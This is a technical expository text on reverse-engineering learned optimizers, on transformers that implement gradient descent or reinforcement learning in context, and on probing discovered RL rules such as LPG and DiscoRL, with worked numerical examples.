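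The researchers tuned each baseline by trying 2,500 settings on each problem. The learned optimizers still had a lower average training loss, which the outer loop had trained them to reduce. On linear regression, momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had lowered it more early on, when losses are large. Its lower average loss therefore does not necessarily mean that its final loss was lower.

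### Plotting the step against the gradient

If the state stays fixed, an optimizer of this type turns one number, the gradient, into another, the change in the parameter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this mapping the update function. They plot it, and call its slope at a gradient of zero the effective learning rate. The plot is two-dimensional however many numbers the state contains, so they can compare the optimizer directly with known techniques.

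| Technique | Plot of parameter change against gradient |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A straight line through the origin, with a fixed slope |
| Gradient clipping | Straight in the middle, flat beyond a threshold |
| Momentum | A line that the velocity shifts up or down |
| RMSProp | A line that becomes shallower after large gradients |

A made-up optimizer with a single unit can illustrate several of these at once:

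h′ = tanh(0.9·h + g), Δx = −0.01·h′.

The tanh function roughly equals its input near zero and always stays between −1 and 1. If h is 0, a gradient of 0.1 changes the parameter by about −0.001. A gradient of 10 changes it by only −0.01 because the function is nearly flat there, so this optimizer clips large gradients. If h is 0.5, the parameter moves by −0.0042 even when the gradient is zero, as it would with momentum.

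### Finding the states where an optimizer settles

An update function describes one state, and a GRU with 256 units has far too many states to plot them all. Fixed points help to narrow the search. A fixed point h* is a state that the optimizer's own update leaves unchanged as long as the gradient keeps some value g*, so that F(h*, g*) = h*. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found fixed points numerically, by adjusting h to minimise

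½‖F(h, g*) − h‖².

A value of zero means h is an exact fixed point, and a small value means h is a slow point, where the state changes very little at each step.

The search can miss some fixed points. With zero gradient, the one-unit optimizer has a single fixed point, at h = 0. If its constant were 2 instead of 0.9, it would have three, at 0 and about ±0.96, and a search that started close to 0 would find only the one at 0. Researchers therefore repeat the search from many starting states. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), which applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or not, took its starting states from the networks' activity. This directs the search to states that the networks use, but may leave out states they would enter on unfamiliar input.

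A simpler linear system can approximate the optimizer near a fixed point. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies this with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system near a "hyperbolic" fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. In a discrete-time system, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the linear approximation has a magnitude of exactly 1. An eigenvalue close to 1 corresponds to a memory that fades very slowly, so the theorem offers the least support for approximating an optimizer's longest memories. In practice this has apparently not caused major problems.

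### How eigenvalues become momentum

Let z = h − h* be the distance from a fixed point with zero gradient. For small z and g,

z′ = J·z + b·g, Δx = w·z′.

The Jacobian matrix J contains the sensitivity of each number in the new state to each number in the old one, and b contains the sensitivities to the gradient. The full expression for Δx also includes the constant w·h*, which must be close to zero, because otherwise the parameter would keep drifting after the gradient vanished.

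An eigenvector of J is a direction in which J only stretches or shrinks the state, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. If J has a full set of eigenvectors, any z is a sum of them in amounts a₁, a₂ and so on. The equations then separate:

aⱼ′ = λⱼ·aⱼ + bⱼ·g, Δx = w₁·a₁′ + w₂·a₂′ + …,

where bⱼ measures how strongly the gradient drives direction j, and wⱼ how strongly that direction affects the step. Each aⱼ follows the momentum formula, with λⱼ in place of 0.9 and a learning rate of −wⱼ·bⱼ. Near its fixed point, a GRU with 256 units is therefore equivalent to 256 momentum rules running side by side.

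The eigenvalue λ determines how long a gradient keeps affecting each rule's updates. With λ = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of its original influence. Its total influence is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its influence on the first step, so the rule's memory is about ten steps long. In general the length is 1/(1 − λ), which gives two steps for λ = 0.5 and a hundred for λ = 0.99.

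This structure can be hard to see in single units. Suppose J maps (z₁, z₂) to (0.7z₁ + 0.2z₂, 0.2z₁ + 0.7z₂), the gradient is added to z₁ only, and Δx = −0.01·(z₁′ + z₂′). A gradient of 1 followed by zeros takes the state through (1, 0), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.53, 0.28). Neither unit looks like a velocity, and the second grows at first, but their sum goes 1, 0.9, 0.81, exactly as in momentum. The eigenvectors of J are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The component along (1, −1) has no effect on the step.

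Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for most of this behaviour in the optimizers they trained on the three smaller tasks. Moving the state along it shifted the update function up or down, as a velocity would. They also found an optimizer for linear regression that performed slightly worse but closely resembled textbook momentum with the best settings for that distribution of problems. Like the recovery of Oja's rule, this agreement with an independently known answer gives some reason to trust the method.

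Each optimizer also had one fixed point to which it always converged. Its state varied between test problems at the start of a run but not by the end, so the final state contains almost no information about which problem the optimizer has just solved. As with DiscoRL, an inspector who wants to know what objective the trained network has learned has to examine that network itself.

### Clipping and schedules

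The update functions were linear for small gradients and flat for large gradients of either sign, which amounts to gradient clipping. The flattening comes partly from the architecture. A GRU computes its new state by mixing the old one with the output of a tanh function, so the state stays bounded, and even an untrained GRU would give a bounded response to an enormous gradient. Training can determine where the flattening starts, relative to the gradients that the optimizer usually receives.

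The optimizer for linear regression also learned a schedule similar to the warm-up and decay that people often use when training networks. Its effective learning rate rose for 25 steps and then fell roughly linearly, although it received no step count. The optimizers for the Rosenbrock function and the two moons did not learn a clear schedule.

The researchers traced the schedule to the optimizer's initial state, which lies some distance from the fixed point. When they set every gradient to zero, the state still drifted towards the fixed point, along a path in a two-dimensional plane. This path is at right angles to the readout weights, so the drift does not move the parameter. It changes only how strongly the optimizer responds to a gradient. A person could build the same kind of clock from two numbers, u and c:

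u′ = 0.9·u + c·g, c′ = 0.98·c, Δx = −0.01·u′.

If c starts at 1, it falls to 0.36 after 50 steps, and a new gradient then has about a third of the effect it would have had at the start.

Linearising this small system at its fixed point, u = 0 and c = 0, would be badly misleading. The term c·g disappears from the linear approximation there, so an inspector who relied on the approximation would conclude that the optimizer ignores gradients. A linear system responds to a gradient in the same way in every state, so linearising at one point can reveal momentum but not a schedule. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the schedule by computing the slope of the full update function at each point along the path.

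### Learning rates that respond to past gradients

RMSProp lowers its learning rate after large gradients. The learned optimizers do this too, but by a mechanism that Maheswaranathan and colleagues consider new. They held the gradient at a constant nonzero value, found the state where the optimizer settled (its fixed point), and repeated this for a range of values. The fixed points formed an S-shaped curve, with the zero-gradient point in the middle and the points for large positive and negative gradients towards the two ends. The update function was shallower near the ends. A run of large gradients therefore pushes the state towards one end of the curve, where the optimizer responds less to the next gradient. Clipping, by contrast, limits the effect of a large gradient at the moment it arrives. The pattern appeared in all three of the smaller tasks.

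The one-unit optimizer has a simple version of this mechanism. The table shows the state it settles into under each of three steady gradients. The effective learning rate is the slope of the update function in that state, and the eigenvalue comes from linearising around that state.

| Steady gradient | Settled state h* | Effective learning rate | Eigenvalue | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
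| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0082 | 0.67 | 3 steps |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0052 | 0.08 | 1 step |

RMSProp stores the size of recent gradients in a separate number and divides by its square root. The one-unit optimizer does neither. Its response weakens because a large h puts it on the flatter part of the tanh function.

### Differences between layers, and between mechanisms

The MNIST optimizer treated parameters in different layers of the network differently, as if tuned for each layer. Nothing in its input identifies the layer, and all copies of the optimizer have the same weights and initial state, so the differences must come from the gradients they receive. The revised paper cautions that this finding is correlational, which leaves open which properties of the gradients the optimizer responds to.

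The adaptation just described might be enough to explain it. In the one-unit example, a layer with steady gradients of 1 would have an effective learning rate about 37 per cent lower than a layer with steady gradients of 0.1. Researchers could test this by multiplying one layer's gradients by a constant before the optimizer receives them. If gradient size is the cause, the optimizer should begin to update that layer as it would one whose gradients are naturally that large.

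The researchers also don't explain how the mechanisms work together. They describe each one separately, but a single state produces them all, and changing one could change the others. In the table, stronger gradients reduce the one-unit optimizer's learning rate and shorten its memory from ten steps to one. An optimizer that combined standard momentum, a clipping threshold and an adaptive learning rate would include every mechanism on the list but still differ from the original. Testing whether a list of mechanisms is complete requires building an optimizer from those mechanisms alone and comparing it with the original. Attempts to extract a formula from a learned optimizer come close to doing this.

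These optimizers were also small. Each took one input and was trained on one narrow family of problems, so separate strategies for different situations would have helped it little. An optimizer meta-trained on a wider distribution of problems might have many fixed points instead of one.

### The optimizer and its problem as one system

The eigenvalues discussed so far describe the optimizer's state when the gradients are an external input. In an actual run, each step changes the parameter, which changes the next gradient. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analysed this feedback loop for simple optimizers on noisy quadratic losses. The loop is stable if all of its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1.

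The two sets of eigenvalues can be very different. Consider momentum with a decay of 0.9 on a single parameter whose loss is ½·c·x², where c is the curvature. Its gradient is c·x, so

v′ = 0.9·v + c·x, x′ = x − η·v′.

The optimizer's own eigenvalue is 0.9 whatever the curvature. The eigenvalues of the loop depend on the product η·c:

- If η·c = 0.1, they are 0.9 ± 0.3i, with a magnitude of 0.95, and x spirals in towards the minimum.
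- If η·c = 4, they are −0.6 and −1.5, and x overshoots further at every step, ending up on alternate sides of the minimum.

The dynamics change from stable to unstable at η·c = 3.8. An inspector could therefore describe the optimizer's memory exactly and still not know whether a particular training run would diverge. Proving that it will not diverge requires either a safeguard or assumptions about both the problem and the optimizer.

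An update function also describes only how a single copy responds. To find the combined effect of thousands of interacting copies, researchers have to either analyse the whole loop or observe complete training runs.

### Studies of complete training runs

*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* takes this last approach. Its optimizers are recurrent networks that trained MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The learned optimizers' steps started larger than those of the hand-designed optimizers and gradually became similar to Adam's. Their updates also contained fewer extreme values than the gradients they received, which fits the finding about clipping.

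The learned optimizers also broke three constraints that gradient descent's updates obey because of symmetries in the network being trained. One constraint applies to the output biases of a classifier, which usually turns its outputs into probabilities using only the differences between them. Adding the same number to every output bias therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradients for those biases must sum to zero. If the gradients are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the biases by −0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, which also sum to zero. Lion changes every parameter by the same amount, η, in a direction set by the sign of an average of recent gradients. Its first step would change the biases by −η, η and η, which sum to η. The learned optimizers broke all three constraints most strongly at the start of a run, when the loss was falling fastest.

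To find out whether this mattered, the researchers penalised it during meta-training. The resulting optimizers were much slower, which they take as a sign that being free to break these constraints is important. However, if an optimizer handles each parameter separately, and its updates must sum to zero whenever three or more gradients do, its update function has to be a straight line through the origin. Enforcing the constraint would therefore also rule out clipping and adaptive learning rates, and losing those could explain the slowdown.

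### Larger and newer optimizers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of a larger learned optimizer in 2025 or 2026. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still describes the internal states of learned optimizers as opaque and their behaviour as hard to interpret.

VeLO is the most obvious candidate for this analysis. It took about 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) describe its behaviour in *VeLO* and list reverse-engineering it as an open question. Its step sizes rise at the start of a run and fall later, and they can differ by up to six orders of magnitude between parts of the same network. None of the hand-designed optimizers that Metz and colleagues examined produced so much variation.

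Although VeLO's schedule resembles the one in the linear regression optimizer, it may work differently, because VeLO receives the completed fraction of the planned run as an input. In runs planned to last between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss fell sharply just before the end of each. The researchers also tried four ways of extending a finished run on 620 tasks. Continuing past the planned end gave the worst final loss of the four on 52 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that VeLO relies heavily on this input. The input also complicates fixed-point analysis, because a fixed point requires constant input and the completed fraction changes at every step. An inspector could hold the fraction at a chosen value, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient, but would need to repeat the analysis for many values.

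Some newer designs leave less for this method to discover. The learned part of the optimizer in *Celo2* is a network with two layers of 8 units and no memory of its own. The optimizer's memory consists of running averages of the gradient and its square, and the decay rate of each average gives its timescale. The user sets the learning rate and its schedule, and a fixed formula rescales the size of each update. Most of the mechanisms in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' catalogue are therefore either explicit in the design or outside the learned network. How the small network combines its inputs is still unknown. The ablations in *Celo2* don't reveal this because they test whether design choices improve performance. For example, removing the rescaling from a simpler version raised a language model's validation loss from 3.81 to 3.96.

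Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, go further and make the memory readable at every step. For each group of up to 256 parameters, their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods. In the basic version there are six, covering the latest gradient, the 2 before it, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. The update is a weighted sum of these averages,

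Δx = −(α₁·S₁ + α₂·S₂ + … + α₆·S₆),

and a network with 37,389 parameters chooses the weights α anew at each step.

An inspector can compare these weights directly with those of known optimizers. Momentum with a decay of 0.9 would always put about 10, 17, 25, 27, 17 and 4 per cent of its total weight on the six periods. Choi and colleagues examined the learned optimizer's weights while it trained a network to classify the nodes of a graph, and found that they varied from step to step and differed from the closest match to Adam's update. When they switched to Adam after 32 steps, the final training loss was 0.30, compared with 0.25 when the learned optimizer continued, so the difference affected the outcome.

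This design gives up some flexibility because all the parameters in a group share the same weights, so the optimizer cannot clip one parameter's gradient without clipping the others in its group. As with the number m in AutoHebb, an inspector can also see exactly which weights the network produces, but not why it produces them.

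## Finding known learning algorithms inside transformers

Choi and colleagues could compare their optimizer with momentum because they had designed its memory to be readable. A transformer's weights have no labels showing what they do, but researchers can work out what weights the network would need to run a particular algorithm. They construct those weights by hand, train a transformer of the same shape in the usual way, and compare the two networks' weights, outputs and internal states.

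### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest construction. The network has to infer a linear function, y = W·x, from examples. Each example is one token (x, y), and the test input is a token (x, 0). The layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that ordinary attention uses to turn the matches between the keys and the query into weights that sum to one.

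Suppose that the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right answer is W = 2, and the question is x = 3. The loss is half the mean squared error. Starting from W = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.2, one step of gradient descent on the N = 2 examples changes W by

(η/N)·Σ yᵢ·xᵢ = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.

The updated model predicts 1 × 3 = 3. An attention layer gives the same prediction if its matrices do the following:

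- the key and query matrices keep x and delete y, so the keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3;
- the value matrix keeps y and flips its sign, so the values are −2 and −4;
- an output matrix multiplies the result by η/N = 0.1.

The matches are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The layer therefore adds 0.1 × (−2 × 3 − 4 × 6) = −3 to the second entry of the question token. Flipping the sign gives the prediction, 3.

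The learned model, W, exists only through its effect on the tokens, and no part of the layer is set aside to store it. The layer also changes the example tokens to (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the second entries are the errors that remain when W = 1. A second identical layer takes another step on these errors and raises the prediction to 4.5, just as a second step of gradient descent raises W to 1.5.

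Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, with ten examples of ten inputs each. After correcting for a scaling factor that does not affect the output, they found that the layer's weights matched the construction. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer's predictions got worse in the same way as gradient descent's. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear regression data, the best possible layer of this type implements one step of gradient descent, which explains why training leads to that solution.

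The match was less complete in deeper networks:

| Trained network | Algorithm that describes it best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | One step of gradient descent | Weights and outputs match |
| One linear layer applied twice | Two steps of GD++ | Weights and outputs match |
| Five different linear layers | Five steps of GD++, with ten tuned constants | Outputs match, but the weights usually could not be aligned |
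| Two layers, with x and y in separate tokens | Copying, then one step of gradient descent | Loss matches, and the first layer becomes sensitive to the neighbouring token |

The deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, so the researchers proposed a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

x ← (I − γ·X·Xᵀ)·x,

where the columns of X are the example inputs. This evens out the curvature of the loss in different directions. With γ = 0.1, for instance, curvatures of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44, so a single learning rate suits both directions better. However, a candidate that researchers have modified and tuned to fit a network is weaker evidence than one they specified in advance.

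### Transformers trained to predict sequences

All these networks were trained on ready-made regression problems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for gradient-based learning in transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are. In the simplest case, each sequence had its own hidden matrix W, which mapped each observation to the next. To learn W by regression, a network first has to pair each observation with the one that follows it.

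The first layer learned to do this by attending to the current and previous tokens, and a probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from its output. When the researchers supplied the pairs themselves, a single linear layer again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. They could also compress a six-layer linear network from 3,200 parameters per attention head to 16 with almost no loss of accuracy, but they found even the compressed expression hard to interpret as optimization.

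The evidence for complete transformers, with seven softmax layers, is less direct. Their prediction error fell over the sequence almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a constructed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well without fitting it to the transformer. Probes also recovered the next observation more accurately from deeper layers. This is expected if the transformer optimizes gradually, but many other algorithms would produce the same trend.

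The researchers tested whether the network might instead be using "induction heads", circuits that find similar past inputs and predict whatever followed them. An induction head needs the softmax to pick out the best match, so they replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its output. For observations with enough dimensions, this barely affected the loss, except in the first layer. The later layers were therefore probably not picking out single matches, as induction heads would.

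The proposed mechanism also explains a specific mistake, which is better evidence for it than good performance alone. When the researchers gave these transformers regression examples as a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, the first layer paired every token with its neighbour. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs, such as y₁ with x₂. The false pairs made the loss rise briefly before it fell, and an explicit least-squares learner given the same pairs had a similar error curve.

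Von Oswald and colleagues call this process mesa-optimization, following Hubinger and colleagues. The inner objective, the squared error of an implicit linear model on the sequence so far, is one of the few learned objectives that anyone has managed to write down. But it ranks possible values of W, not actions or outcomes in the world, so it describes how the network learns, not what an agent would pursue. "Search" is also only a loose description of the process, because the layer in the worked example reduces the loss without computing it or comparing alternatives.

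The researchers also designed a "mesa-layer", which has a least-squares solver built in. At each token it computes

Φ = (Σ v·kᵀ)·(Σ k·kᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹,

where k and v are the keys and values so far and λ controls how strongly the layer favours small weights. With the x's as keys, the y's as values and 1/λ = 0.1, the worked example gives 10/5.1 ≈ 1.96 in a single layer, compared with 1 after one gradient step. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than the seven-layer transformers, although the mesa-layer has to process tokens one at a time, which slows training. As with test-time training layers, the outer loop still determines the keys and values that the solver works on.

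### Reinforcement learning algorithms

Researchers have since constructed transformers that run reinforcement learning algorithms. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, estimates q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it computes the temporal-difference (TD) error,

δ = r + γ·q(s′, a′) − q(s, a),

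where r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount on future reward. If r = 1, γ = 0.5, and the old and new estimates are 2 and 4, then δ = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the old estimate was too low. With q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features, the weights w change by α·δ·φ(s, a), for a learning rate α. This is a "semi-gradient" method because it treats the target, r + γ·q(s′, a′), as fixed even though it also depends on w.

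In actor-critic methods, the critic uses the TD error to improve its estimates of how good each state is. The actor, which chooses the actions, uses the same error to make an action more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that one linear attention layer can carry out either update exactly. For SARSA, each column of the input describes one step, using φ(s, a), γ·φ(s′, a′) and r, and the last column contains w and the number 1. The constructed weights make the match between a step and the last column equal to

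r·1 + γ·w·φ(s′, a′) − w·φ(s, a),

which is the TD error. The value is α·φ(s, a), so adding up the values in proportion to the matches, and averaging over the steps, gives the SARSA update.

Liang and Lai then trained such layers to reproduce a teacher's updates in 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions. For both algorithms, the relevant trained weights pointed in the same direction as the constructed ones (a cosine similarity of 1.000). In 100 new environments, the layers' rewards closely followed the teachers'. They also prove that training converges exponentially fast to the constructed weights, up to a scaling factor, if it starts close enough to them and the environments are varied enough.

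The result resembles the recovery of a planted plasticity rule. It shows that training can find the constructed weights and that an inspector could recognise them, but the outer loop's targets already contained the algorithm. The researchers also supplied w in the input, and a separate procedure outside the layer used the updated w to choose actions. When they replaced a precomputed part of the actor's update with raw features, the layer no longer recovered that update exactly.

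Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that a network's resemblance to an algorithm is less surprising when the network was trained to imitate it. They instead studied a network trained on the accuracy of its value estimates. One linear attention layer runs repeatedly, appending its updated estimate w to the input each time, so each pass performs one temporal-difference (TD) update. The error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the amount of data. An inspector could read every intermediate estimate in the context, though these are vectors, not the written reasoning that "chain of thought" usually refers to. The weights constructed to implement these updates are a global minimum of the training loss, and they emerged in small experiments.

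Ordinary softmax attention needs a different algorithm. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs one with two attention heads per layer. It changes each state's estimate by a weighted average of the TD errors from all steps, with more weight on steps from similar states. The paper's guarantee that the estimates improve with depth requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of the weight in each state's average to be on that state itself. At γ = 0.9 this is over 95 per cent, which leaves little room for generalising between states. The algorithm estimates the value of a fixed policy but does not improve the policy. The transformer's parameters are again a global minimum of a training loss, but training is not guaranteed to reach them.

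Proving that a transformer could implement an algorithm is weak evidence that a trained transformer uses it, because the same can be proved for so many algorithms. Wu and colleagues prove that transformers can approximate, over a fixed number of steps, any sufficiently regular learner with a state, an update rule and a decision rule. This covers versions of Thompson sampling, UCB, SARSA and many others.

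Wu and colleagues also trained transformers to choose which tools to consult before answering a question. The transformers' choices came closest to the optimal planner's when training rewarded the final outcome, and closest to those of a rule that looks only one step ahead when it rewarded immediate progress. Probes recovered the networks' beliefs about equally well in both cases, so the difference seems to lie in how the networks used them.

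### Starting from the trained network

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, did not assume that their transformer used a textbook algorithm. The three-layer network received a record of exploration in a new environment, followed by a current state, and had to output the best action. The outer loop trained it on correct actions without specifying how to compute them. One set of tasks used a 5 × 5 grid and the other used branching mazes. In both, the appearance of each location and the position of the reward changed between tasks. In the grid, the network performed almost perfectly after encountering the reward once, and it often took shortcuts through places absent from the record.

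The researchers first looked for two standard strategies, relying on value estimates and planning. A learner that relies on values should have a usable estimate of how good each state is. In the mazes, a probe could recover such estimates only within two or three steps of the reward. In the grid, it could recover them everywhere, but it did better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance instead of by the available moves, which suggests that the network represented geometry. A planner should look up the states between its position and the goal, but the network still chose correctly when the researchers blocked access to its memories of those states at decision time.

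They then worked backwards from the output to find what the network did need. In the grid, the network seems to assign coordinates to each location, calculate the angle from the current position to the goal, and move in that direction. Probes recovered the coordinates and the angle by the second layer. Blocking that layer's attention to memories near the current state or the goal hurt performance, which suggests that the network compares the two positions there.

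The mazes had 127 states, and going left or right was the best move in only six of them, all on the path from the entrance to the reward. As it processes the record, the network appears to mark memories that lie on this path. At decision time it checks whether any memory of its current state has the mark, and if none does, it heads back towards the entrance. When the researchers restricted the last layer to memories of the current state, the output hardly changed. When they also excluded memories on the path, the network did worse.

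Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither value-based learning nor planning. That depends partly on how planning is defined, since marking a path outwards from the reward closely resembles planning in advance and storing the result. Their evidence also comes from probes and ablations, mainly on the best of five trained networks, rather than from a working reconstruction of either strategy. Still, a search for SARSA or actor-critic would have missed the marked memories. The angle is also useful to an inspector because it shows where the network is heading in its current lifetime, although the outer loop had already fixed the reward as its target.

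### The dispute over language models

According to *Learning without training* (2025), a prominent hypothesis is that in-context learning in language models is a form of implicit gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi published the main objections in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent from the claim that the weights of real language models do.

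Shen and colleagues point out that most of the supporting experiments trained transformers directly on sets of examples, while language models train on ordinary text. The later work on sequence prediction partly answers this objection, but it used synthetic sequences. Shen's group also calculated that the 2022 construction, at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99 per cent zeros, far more than the real ones have. This mismatch is less damaging than it sounds, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors, and adjusting the matrices to match, would remove most of the zeros without changing the computation. An inspector therefore cannot simply look for the constructed matrices in a language model.

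The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed noticeably when the researchers reordered eight examples. One reply is that each token in a language model can use only earlier tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work showing that the construction then becomes online gradient descent, which processes the examples in sequence and may never reach the best solution. Online learning depends on order, but Shen and colleagues found that prompting was more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with two online methods.

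They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between a prompted and a fine-tuned model than between two prompted models that saw the examples in different orders. These results are evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence about gradient descent on a small implicit model because, as the researchers acknowledge, they could test only a few of the places where that model might be.

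Some arguments in favour of the hypothesis prove too little. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) derives an exact equivalence between softmax attention and one gradient step in a "reference model". For linear attention, the basic identity is

Σ v·(k·q) = (Σ v·kᵀ)·q,

whose right-hand side has the form of a gradient update applied to the query. This is true for any keys and values, including those of an untrained network with random weights, so it cannot show what training has produced. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a similar correspondence with reinforcement learning for prompts that contain scored answers. To count as evidence about a trained model, such a correspondence has to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

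*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that learning from prompts resembles both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, so similar behaviour does not settle which algorithm a model uses. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes evidence that in larger language models, learning from a few examples depends mainly on attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Such a model may mostly be recognising a task it already knows, in which case there might be little learning for gradient descent to explain. The same model could also use gradient descent for some tasks and function vectors for others.

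Researchers can tell some of these candidates apart by changing one example at a time. In the worked example, raising the first y by 1 raises the gradient-descent prediction by 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3 but leaves a nearest-neighbour prediction unchanged, because the second example is closer to the question. Raising the second y by 1 raises the gradient-descent prediction by 0.6 and the nearest-neighbour prediction by 1. To find out where in the network the computation happens, researchers would also have to change the network's internal states and check that the output changes by the amount the algorithm predicts.

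## Probing and ablating discovered reinforcement learning rules

Researchers could look for gradient descent inside transformers because they already knew what gradient descent computes. Rules such as DiscoRL are harder to study this way because the agents' predictions have no predefined meaning, so researchers have to find out what the predictions mean as well as how the rule uses them.

### How a prediction acquires a meaning

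Most hand-designed reinforcement learning algorithms train an agent to estimate a value function, the total discounted reward it expects from each state. The agent usually updates these estimates by bootstrapping, or using one prediction as part of the target for another. In SARSA, for example, the target is the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action.

Bootstrapping lets an agent learn from rewards that lie beyond the stretch of experience used for a single update. Suppose an agent updates after every 20 steps and a reward arrives at step 50, so no stretch contains both step 1 and the reward. The agent can still update its prediction at step 41 using the reward, its prediction at step 21 using the one at step 41, and its prediction at step 1 using the one at step 21.

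DiscoRL keeps some familiar parts. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the DiscoRL paper, each agent outputs a policy π, an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction about its policy. It also outputs two vectors with no preset meaning: y, which depends on the observation, and z, which depends on the action too. The meta-network is an LSTM that runs backwards through a short stretch of experience. It takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, and produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then reduces

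L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux,

where D measures the distance between two probability distributions, and L_aux trains the value estimates and the auxiliary policy prediction.

For example, suppose that y has two categories with probabilities of 0.5 each, and that the target is (0.8, 0.2). If D is the KL divergence, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, applied to the scores that produce the probabilities, moves y to about (0.65, 0.35). This calculation doesn't depend on what the categories stand for. They acquire a meaning only because the meta-network that sets the targets also takes the predictions as input when it sets later targets. One rule might push the first category towards 0.9 when a reward is near and another might push it towards 0.1, but both could train identical policies if each used its convention consistently.

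### Learned Policy Gradient rediscovers values

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced an earlier rule of this kind, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in 2020. Agents trained with LPG output a policy and a prediction, which consists of 30 probabilities with no preset meaning. At each step the rule receives the reward, an end-of-episode signal, the discount, the probability of the chosen action, and the predictions for the current and next states. It never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments. The rule outputs a target for the prediction and a number that sets how far to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action.

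The researchers meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds and chains of states in which the first action determines a reward much later. Agents updated every 20 steps, while most episodes lasted 20 to 2,000 steps, so the outer loop favoured rules whose predictions could carry information across updates.

To find out what the predictions meant, the researchers held an agent's policy fixed and let LPG update only its predictions. Some of the 30 predicted numbers became large near rewards, and the increase spread to neighbouring states, as it would for a value function. They then trained a small network to calculate true values from the 30 numbers and tested it on ten new grid worlds. At LPG's own discount of 0.995, the network was almost as accurate as a standard temporal-difference method. It could also recover values at discounts as low as 0.9, which would not be possible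 from a single value estimate.

A single discounted value cannot distinguish a near reward from a distant one. At a discount of 0.995, a reward of 1 that is 2 steps away and a reward of 1.5 that is 83 steps away are both worth 0.99. At a discount of 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.81 and the distant one almost nothing. LPG's predictions contained enough information to distinguish many such cases.

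Because of the reservoir effect, decoding values does not prove that LPG relies on them. Better evidence that the predictions are useful comes from a version of LPG that was given an ordinary value function and learned only the policy update. Its meta-training was more stable, but the resulting rule performed much worse on the training environments. Both versions were meta-trained, so this is a fairer comparison than removing the predictions from a finished rule.

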